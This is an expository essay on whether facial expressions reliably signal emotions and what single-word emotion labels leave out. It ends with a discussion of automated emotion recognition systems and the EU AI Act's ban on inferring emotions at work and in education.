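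Posed expressions avoid this problem, but they show what people think an emotion looks like. Le Mau and colleagues found that even professional actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, not anger or sadness. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, ordinary people in Japan who worked from written scenarios clearly produced the expected expressions only for happiness and surprise. They clearly produced all the expected expressions when they had photographs to copy, so they were able to make the faces.

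### Word lists, repeated trials and chosen faces

People agree much more when they look at posed faces and choose from a list of emotions. A 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady covered 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants. According to Barrett, people in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85% of the time, and people in cultures less similar to the United States did so about 72% of the time. Nearly all the studies offered a short list of answers, and only four used spontaneous expressions.

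Participants who must choose between anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise can't answer that a scowling man looks puzzled. Carroll and Russell found that people called the same scowl "determined" or "puzzled" when an accompanying story suggested it. When people can use any words they like, agreement is moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones. They may say that a scowling person looks sad, confused or hungry, or doesn't want company.

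A list of words cannot by itself explain why so many people choose "anger" for a scowl instead of "sadness". Barrett accepts that a list makes answers agree only when people already know which word goes with which face. People in cities could have learned this from picture books and television, but that explanation works less well for remote societies with little contact with Western culture. For people in those societies, Barrett relies on what they could learn during the experiment.

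Hoemann and colleagues tested this with people in the United States and China and with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The researchers invented vocal sounds and paired them with emotion categories for which the participants had no word. Participants chose the "correct" sound more often than chance, at rates similar to those in earlier studies of supposedly universal sounds. Participants couldn't have recognised invented sounds, so they must have learned the pairings during the trials. In another experiment, American children matched a puffed-out "blowfish" face to the made-up word "pax" about as often as they matched the standard faces to emotion words.

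These experiments show that people could have passed the earlier tests without recognising anything, but not that they actually passed them that way.

The choice of faces may matter too. The standard poses go back to Darwin, who took them from drawings and photographs rather than from watching angry people. Srinivasan and Martinez searched the internet for emotion words in six languages and collected more than seven million pictures of faces. They found 35 patterns of facial movement in the results for all six languages, and none matched the standard poses. When people labelled these faces freely, they associated 17 patterns with happiness, five with anger, four with sadness and one with disgust.

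Barrett takes this as evidence against prototypes. It does count against a single angry face, but a basic emotion theorist can reply that searches in six languages would be unlikely to have found the same five angry faces if people expressed anger differently in every situation. However, online pictures are a poor sample of everyday expressions, because people choose which to post and how to describe them.

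### Evidence from small-scale societies

Ekman and his colleagues studied people in remote parts of the South Pacific around 1970. In matching tasks, participants generally chose the expected faces, although the tasks had the weaknesses that Barrett describes. Another of Ekman's studies is harder to explain by those weaknesses. He asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story, and filmed them. He then showed films of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose which of six emotions each person was showing.

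| Emotion in the story | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 73% |
| Sadness | 68% |
| Anger | 51% |
| Disgust | 46% |
| Surprise | 27% |
| Fear | 18% |

American students chose from a list of emotions to label expressions posed by Fore people from Papua New Guinea. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The list can't explain why a Fore man's idea of an angry face looked angry to the Americans. However, the sample was tiny, and the expressions were posed rather than spontaneous.

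Studies since 2008 have used more varied methods and found less agreement. When Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, labelled faces in their own words, they gave the expected emotion words no more often than chance. They consistently saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western participants usually call afraid as a threat to attack.

Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces. In free labelling, the Hadza called the scowling face angry 65% of the time, but they also often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry. The 65% figure therefore supports basic emotion theory only to the extent that they used the word less for the other faces. When they had to choose which of two faces matched a story, they did best if one was pleasant and the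 other unpleasant.

An isolated face may mainly show whether things are going well or badly, but this can't be true of every face. Observers couldn't tell from tennis players' faces whether the players had just won or lost a point.

Some participants in small-scale societies don't mention an inner state. The Himba of Namibia and the Hadza often describe what a person is doing, such as by saying that a wide-eyed woman is "looking". In the early studies, when participants said something like "he is stupid", the researchers asked them for a word for a feeling. This would have made the answers seem more like those of Americans than they were.

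These results are a problem for the view that everyone recognises the same few expressions, but less so for the idea that an expression can have a meaning of its own within a community. If Trobriand Islanders agree that a gasping face is a threat, they share a meaning for it, though a London cinema audience would give it a different one. The best test would be to observe how people in such societies move their faces when they are really angry or sad. In their review, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured this.

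### The case for a link between expressions and emotions

Ekman never claimed that angry people always scowl. He held that each emotion has a family of related expressions, and that social norms he called display rules lead people to hide or alter what they show. These two ideas can explain many cases in which angry people don't scowl, provided that basic emotion theorists say in advance where the rules apply.

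Keltner and Cordaro have changed the theory further. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch, and in how an expression unfolds. On this view, studies that count only facial movements miss much of the signal. A wife whose face hardly moves may still sound furious. But if any of these channels can substitute for the others, almost any behaviour could count as a signal of anger, so researchers must again state their predictions beforehand.

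People blind from birth spontaneously make much the same variety of facial movements as sighted people, which suggests that people don't learn all these movements by watching others. Barrett and colleagues point out that neither group reliably produces the predicted expression for each emotion. Blind people are worse at posing the standard faces on request, so people may partly learn from sight how an emotion is supposed to look.

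The largest study in support of a link comes from Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, who used millions of videos instead of posed photographs. The method had several stages:

1. English speakers in India looked at 186,744 short clips from YouTube and chose emotion words for the faces.
2. A neural network learned to assign 16 of these labels to faces.
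3. Another network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 social contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting.
4. The researchers compared how often each expression occurred in each context across 12 regions of the world.

The researchers also ran a version with another three million videos, using written descriptions to identify the context. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that expressions labelled "amusement" tended to occur with practical jokes, and those labelled "pain" with weightlifting, wherever the videos came from. The associations were 70% preserved across the 12 regions. This figure describes how similar the patterns were from region to region, not the share of videos in which the network found the expected expression.

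Barrett objects that the network learned what one group of English speakers in India believed about faces, and that the researchers then applied those beliefs to the whole world. The people who labelled the clips could also see the surroundings. If they called a smile "joy" because it was at a wedding, the labels already contained some of the context the researchers wanted to compare them with. Nobody could check what the people in the videos felt.

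These are good reasons not to treat the labels as emotions. But if the researchers had replaced "amusement" and "pain" with numbers from 1 to 16, they would still have found that similar facial movements occur in similar situations in many parts of the world. This is hard to explain if facial movements have no regular relation to situations. The finding doesn't show that the movements express emotions, since Fridlund would also expect people at weddings to need similar social signals. People who upload videos may also have learned from one another how to behave on camera.

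*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoided depending on one country's labels by asking 5,833 people in six countries to copy faces from photographs and rate the expressions for 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these ratings from facial movements, regardless of people's appearance or location, and found 28 separate dimensions of meaning. One weakness is that people may exaggerate whatever they think a face shows when they copy it.

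*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) partly answers the complaint that nobody asked what the people in the videos felt. The researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the experiences people reported. This supports a link between faces and feelings, but it can't show whether the link is innate, because people in all these places could have learned similar habits.

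### Dialects of expression

Elfenbein and Ambady also found that people interpret facial expressions from their own culture better than those from elsewhere. According to Elfenbein's *dialect theory*, people everywhere share much of the language of expression, but each culture makes small changes to it. Similarly, a Texan and a Glaswegian both speak English, but each has less trouble understanding a neighbour.

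In a 2007 study, Elfenbein and colleagues asked students in Canada and Gabon to pose ten emotions so that their friends would understand them. A later study did something similar in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. Barrett and colleagues judge that the two studies provide moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, with cultural variations, but weaker evidence of one for sadness. An American might therefore recognise a Gabonese student's angry pose more easily than the same student's sad one.

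Barrett's theory also predicts that people will read faces from their own culture better, because they have learned similar categories, so this advantage alone can't decide between her theory and dialect theory. A better test would check whether people's mistakes match the differences in facial movement between cultures. If two cultures pose anger almost identically but sadness differently, dialect theory predicts that their members will misread each other's sadness more often than each other's anger. That result would still apply only to posed expressions, and Barrett and colleagues think real expressions vary far more than the word "dialect" suggests.

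### Does dependence on context rule out a meaning of its own?

*Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) describes general agreement that certain facial displays accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but says the link is weak and variable. Barrett and colleagues likewise accept that a scowl sometimes expresses anger, but deny that it is *the* expression of anger. This conclusion is much weaker than the strong claim, and most current basic emotion theorists could accept it.

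In Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, Barrett says that if scowls had evolved to communicate anger, actors should pose them for "anger and only anger". That would follow if emotions and expressions matched one to one, but Keltner and Cordaro say the links are probabilistic. A scowl can then be a sign of anger even if people sometimes scowl without being angry or are angry without scowling. Dark clouds are likewise a sign of rain, though they often pass without it and are more likely to bring it in some seasons than in others.

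The word "here" shows another way something can depend on context and still have a meaning of its own. It refers to Paris when a speaker is in Paris and to a kitchen when she is in a kitchen. The places people have called "here" have almost nothing in common. Yet the word has a fixed rule of use, roughly that it refers to where the speaker is. Listeners know from this rule which part of the context determines the place.

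A scowl might work similarly. According to the appraisal theory of Scherer and colleagues, lowered brows reflect an obstacle, which could be a rude customer, a difficult crossword or a jar that won't open. Of these, only the customer would normally make the person angry. This would explain why scowls are such poor evidence of anger in particular but still have meaning. Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, suggest something similar about smiles. They accept that people smile with many feelings, but point out that drawing back the lips seems to serve as appeasement in aggressive encounters in humans and other primates.

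The comparison is limited because English speakers agree on the rule for "here" and can correct a foreigner who breaks it, but nobody has found a rule for scowls that covers anger, heartburn and bad puns. Researchers could define "obstacle" broadly enough to cover all three, but observers could then infer very little from a scowl. The example of "here" shows only that step 5 does not follow from variation alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether scowls have such a rule.

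Barrett's definition of context is also a problem because it includes the observer's brain, with everything it has learned. On that definition, even the printed word "anger" has no meaning apart from context, since it means nothing to someone who can't read English. The strong claim is then almost certainly true, but it is no longer specific to faces. A more interesting version, which research could show to be false, is that scowls have no stable tendency to indicate anger across situations, beyond whatever people have learned from their culture.

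### Findings that would decide the question

Both sides expect context to change how people label a face, so more demonstrations of this won't settle the dispute. The table lists findings on which the two sides should disagree.

| What researchers would measure | Probabilistic basic emotion theory predicts | The strong claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| How much a scowl raises the odds of anger in many everyday situations | It raises them in most situations, apart from exceptions named in advance | The effect varies widely and is often absent or reversed |
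| Spontaneous expressions in small-scale societies | The same links with emotions as elsewhere, though perhaps weak ones | Links that depend on local categories and habits |
| Free labelling of spontaneous faces, with no face repeated | People use "angry" more for scowls than for other faces, even without contact with Western culture | Any such difference depends on what people have learned |
| How quickly people learn new meanings for expressions | They learn to link scowls with anger faster than with joy | They learn both equally fast, once earlier experience is taken into account |

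The best start would be for researchers to film people in everyday life for weeks, across many situations, and repeatedly ask what they feel, including when nothing emotional seems to be happening. This would finally show how often people scowl without being angry. Researchers would have to compare moments with and without a scowl in the same kind of situation, since a scowl during an argument may seem informative only because people are angrier in arguments.

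A stable link between expressions and emotions in everyday life would still not prove that evolution produced it, because everyone in a town could have learned the same habit. Learning experiments could help separate the two explanations, but adults have seen thousands of angry scowls before they enter a laboratory. Young children have seen fewer, and Barrett cites research in which they learned new emotional categories for facial movements after only 12 minutes of experience. If they learned that a scowl meant joy as easily as they learned that it meant anger, that would seriously challenge basic emotion theory.

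## What an emotion label keeps and what it loses

When researchers repeatedly ask people what they feel, they mostly collect single words, such as "angry". Each word is a summary. "Angry" covers the manager who finds the wrong figures, a driver whose parked car somebody scraped, and a teenager whose father read her diary. They are angry about different things and at different targets. They also differ in how much they can do about it and in their appeals. The manager wants the figures corrected, the driver wants money, and the teenager may want her father to admit he was wrong.

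Barrett doubts that a scowl by itself means anger, but she describes an emotion word as an efficient way to communicate a whole pattern of features without listing them. People can see a fly freeze, a rat run and a human gasp, and call all three afraid, although the movements have nothing in common. They group these reactions by their goal, which is to escape a threat. The word "afraid" conveys that goal but leaves out the movements, which someone trying to catch the rat would need to know.

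Barrett compares the typical instance of an emotion to the average American household, which had 2.53 people in 2020. She calls such an average a fiction because no real household has 2.53 people. A planner could still use it to estimate that 10,000 households contain about 25,300 people, but shouldn't use it to decide how many beds one family needs.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose researchers record 100 episodes of anger, half between partners and half between strangers. In each one, the angry person either wants the other person to repair some damage or is threatening them.

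| | Want repair | Threaten | Best guess | Correct guesses | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 40 | 10 | Repair | 40 of 50 | 0.72 bits |
| Strangers | 5 | 45 | Threat | 45 of 50 | 0.47 bits |
| All episodes | 45 | 55 | Threat | 55 of 100 | 0.99 bits |

1. An observer who knows only that somebody is angry does best by always guessing a threat, because threats are slightly more common. This guess is right 55% of the time.
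2. An observer who also knows the relationship can guess repair for partners and a threat for strangers. That gives 40 + 45 correct guesses, or 85%.
3. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If p is the share of angry people who want repair, the uncertainty is −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p). For all 100 episodes, p is 0.45 and the result is 0.99 bits, so the label leaves the observer almost as uncertain as a coin toss would.
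4. For partners, p is 0.80 and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. For strangers, p is 0.10 and it is 0.47 bits. Each group makes up half of the episodes, so the average is about 0.60 bits.

Knowing the relationship therefore removes about 0.40 bits of uncertainty about what the person wanted. Researchers lose this information when they record "anger" but not who was angry with whom. Barrett argues that a signal has meaning only in relation to other signals, borrows the idea of relative information from the same theory, and thinks researchers should measure it.

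How much the loss matters depends on what people use the label for. A researcher who only wants to count angry episodes in two cities loses nothing, while a marriage counsellor loses a great deal. The answer is less obvious for a police officer called to a quarrel. Suppose that missing a threat is ten times as bad as mistaking a wish to repair the relationship for a threat. An officer who prepares for a threat every time makes 45 minor mistakes, for a weighted total of 45. An officer who goes by the relationship makes five minor mistakes and ten serious ones, for a weighted total of 105. The second officer is right far more often but does worse overall, so it is better to ignore the relationship for this purpose.

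The example also doesn't show what people learn from the label, because everybody in it is angry. Without the label, an observer would also have to consider grief, joy and boredom.

### The same word for different experiences

In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people to record their emotions on their phones for about a week. For each entry, participants could tick words from a list, tick words and answer four open questions, or talk to a chatbot. They made 505 entries, and the researchers looked for recurring themes in the written ones.

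Participants who chose "Sleepy" meant quite different things. One had spent the night on a train, another had just woken up, and another felt lazy at work. "Tired" covered both a walk of several hours and a long struggle with a technical problem. Few people would call sleepiness an emotion, so a participant who chose the single word "Depressed" is a better example. The written entry described puffy eyes and a fight with a spouse who was "not at all ready to understand me". A friend who saw only the label might suggest seeing a doctor, while one who had read the entry would probably ask about the marriage.

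Ticking more words did not always help. Participants chose 3.6 words on average. One who had just solved a problem ticked "Energetic" and "Excited", but only the written explanation revealed that the participant had been stuck until a conversation with a friend. About a third of participants found the list too limited. People wanted to add words such as "disrespected" and "betrayed", which, unlike "angry", indicate something about what another person has done.

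Participants chose when to use the open questions or the chatbot, and did so in only 72 of the 505 entries. The study therefore shows that one label can cover very different experiences, but not how often this happens. Most participants were well educated, and all came from the same country.

### What authors felt, expressed and were read as feeling

A label can also depend on who assigns it. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts that combined words and a picture from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. The participants described the event behind each post, what they had felt and what they had expressed. Three readers then looked at each of 1,440 posts and tried to work out the poster's answers.

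In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author felt differed from the main one they expressed. This was true of 13% of posts that expressed anger and 7% of those that expressed sadness. Readers did much worse than usual when the two emotions differed.

The table uses F1 scores to show how well readers' labels matched the posts' actual emotions. A reader's F1 for anger is high if most of the posts they call angry really are angry and they miss few angry posts. A perfect score is 1.

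| Comparison | Anger | Sadness | Average of six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with author | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Reader with another reader | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Reader with author, where the reader understood the event worst | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Reader with author, where the reader understood the event best | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Readers agreed with one another more than with the author, so researchers who collect only readers' labels could easily mistake agreement for accuracy. Asking more readers does not solve this problem, since a majority vote among the three readers scored only 0.48.

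The last two rows compare the quarter of cases where the reader's account of the event least resembled the author's with the quarter where it most resembled it. Readers who understood what had happened were much better at recognising sadness and somewhat better at recognising anger. Some of the difference may come from the posts, because an author who explains clearly what happened may also be clearer about the emotion. The authors also recalled events they had chosen to fit a particular emotion, so their labels are not a perfect standard.

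### The case for labels

People seem to like labels. In the phone study, participants used the quick mode, which took about a minute and did not require them to name anybody, for 433 of the 505 entries (85.7%). One participant was happy to share the name of an emotion but not the reason for it. Similarly, an employee can tell her manager that she is upset without mentioning her divorce. But privacy cannot explain everyone's choice, because participants who worried more about sharing their emotions were less likely to use the quick mode.

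In conversation, the listener can often supply what the label leaves out. If a wife tells her husband "your sister is angry", he may know at once that the anger is about an unpaid loan, and that his sister will want an apology before the money. A stranger who finds the word in a database ten years later doesn't have the background to infer either.

Researchers also need labels to compare episodes. Even Barrett's evidence about how often angry people scowl depends on someone deciding which episodes were anger. Labels can also help with prediction. Researchers could not have found that angry people tend to reconcile later, while contemptuous people tend not to, if they had recorded both emotions only as "negative emotion".

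More detail can make it harder to generalise. Barrett suggests that a brain that relies only on broad features, such as "threat", may overgeneralise, while one that relies too heavily on sensory detail may struggle to apply what it has learned to a new situation. Her hypothesis is about brains, but a researcher with 100 unique stories of anger faces a similar difficulty.

### Alternatives to a single word

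Researchers can replace the label or add to it. The table compares three ways of doing so.

| Record | What it can add to "angry" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal profile | Whom the person blames and how much power he or she feels | Other people rate it badly |
| Free description | The people involved, their history and the order of events | Slow, revealing and hard to compare |
| Label with recorded context | A few facts chosen in advance | Misses whatever nobody thought to include |

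An *appraisal profile* is a set of ratings of how a person evaluated an event. It would distinguish the manager, who can discipline somebody, from an equally angry employee who can do nothing. It might not distinguish a wife who wants her husband to make amends from a stranger who wants to frighten him, since both may blame him and feel equally powerful.

The person who had the emotion has to supply the appraisal profile. Bagdon and colleagues asked people who had written posts about emotional events to rate 21 appraisals, and asked readers to guess those ratings. Readers' errors were about as large as if they had given every post the average rating, though they guessed some appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was, better than others. So a more detailed record is not necessarily more accurate, at least when an outsider fills it in.

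*Free description* keeps the most information, including feelings that change as an event unfolds. But two people who would both tick "angry" may write accounts that have almost no words in common, so someone has to decide whether they match. Singh and colleagues had three researchers code the entries independently and settle disagreements by discussion, which is manageable for 72 entries but would be very slow for 7,200 posts. Descriptions also depend on how well people write and how much they are willing to reveal.

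*A label with recorded context* is the easiest improvement. The example of the 100 episodes shows how much one extra fact can add, but it has to be a relevant one. The quick mode in the phone study listed circumstances such as caffeine, medication and a change in temperature, but not a conversation or a quarrel. A participant who had just fought with a spouse could have completed every screen without recording the fight.

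Adding every possible fact would leave too few examples of each combination. Ten emotion words, five kinds of relationship and four kinds of event make 200 combinations, so 505 entries would provide fewer than three examples of each on average. A study of sleep and mood may need to include caffeine, but for studies of anger and sadness, the most useful additions are probably who the other person was, what had happened and what the angry or sad person wanted.

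### Labels in automated systems

*Towards Context-sensitive Emotion Recognition* (Mukherjee, 2025) describes the traditional approach to building software that recognises emotions. A program measures movements of the face or body and learns from labelled examples which emotion to assign to them. This works only if the examples are labelled correctly and similar movements have the same meaning where people use the program. EMOTIC, a widely available image collection, has 26 emotion labels, all chosen by onlookers. It contains no information about who the onlookers were, so researchers cannot check how their backgrounds affected their choices.

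Context-aware systems also use the surroundings, the words or a description of the event, with varying benefit. Bagdon and colleagues trained models to label the posts, then trained them again with the author's description of the event in place of the post's text. In models that also saw the pictures, this change raised the average F1 score from 0.51 to 0.60. Most of the gain came from joy, surprise and disgust. Sadness rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, and anger fell from 0.45 to 0.43. In models that saw no pictures, anger rose by 0.05.

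*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 3,746 questions about 646 video clips. The questions cover what caused an emotion, how the person managed its expression and how it affected others. In one clip, a customer tells a shop employee that he is going to steal a pair of shoes, and the employee remains friendly. The people who prepared the test described the employee as surprised and anxious, although the exchange looks pleasant from the employee's manner alone.

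The models did much worse than people. They often took the displayed behaviour for the real feeling, and sometimes described plausible events that were not in the video. Li and colleagues got better results by making a model support each step of its reasoning with observed facts and with what the event meant to each person. Even a system that scored perfectly on such clips might still misread a couple's quarrel, because a short video may not show how loudly the wife usually speaks or how the last quarrel ended.

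Mukherjee adds that systems trained on one dataset may fail in new settings, and that few measure their own uncertainty. Where mistakes could cause harm, such as in healthcare, no answer may be better than a doubtful one.

Norms are another weakness. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, with 598 people from an earlier study, half of them European American and half Latin American. These people had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would more strongly express emotions that tie people to others, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans said this of emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

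When the researchers asked the models to answer as members of each group, all six gave stronger expression to emotions that tie people together than to other emotions, for both groups. This was wrong for European Americans, even though the models' training texts probably cover them well. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Oddly, they matched Latin Americans' answers better when the questions were in English instead of Spanish.

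Five of the six models correctly expressed emotions such as anger more strongly than shame and guilt. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better. The study tested how models express emotions on someone's behalf, so it is only indirect evidence of how they would interpret a real person's expression.

### Limits on emotion recognition in the European Union

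The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education from *biometric data*, such as their faces or voices. For example, an employer may not use software to judge from a video call whether an employee is angry. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

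The European Commission's *Recital 44* sets out the Act's two kinds of reason. The first is scientific. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies, so the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and may not work well in new settings. Barrett and her colleagues raise much the same problems about scowls. The second reason is that employers and schools have power over the people whose emotions they would infer, and could treat them unfairly as a result.

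The ban is narrower than the scientific reason alone would suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that it covers hiring and school admissions but not customers or emotions inferred from written text. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. A customer's voice is no easier to interpret than an employee's, so the difference in power explains the exclusion of customers better than the science does. The Act's rules for high-risk systems still apply to emotion recognition outside work and education.

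The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but the Commission's guidelines interpret them narrowly, so an employer cannot use them to monitor staff for stress or burnout. The ban does not cover systems that detect pain or tiredness, because the Act does not count these as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that tiredness can be hard to tell from an emotion in practice.

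The Act also distinguishes an expression from an emotion label. It allows software to detect that an employee is frowning or has raised his voice, as long as nobody uses this to infer what he feels. A manager who receives the software's report might still conclude that the employee is angry.
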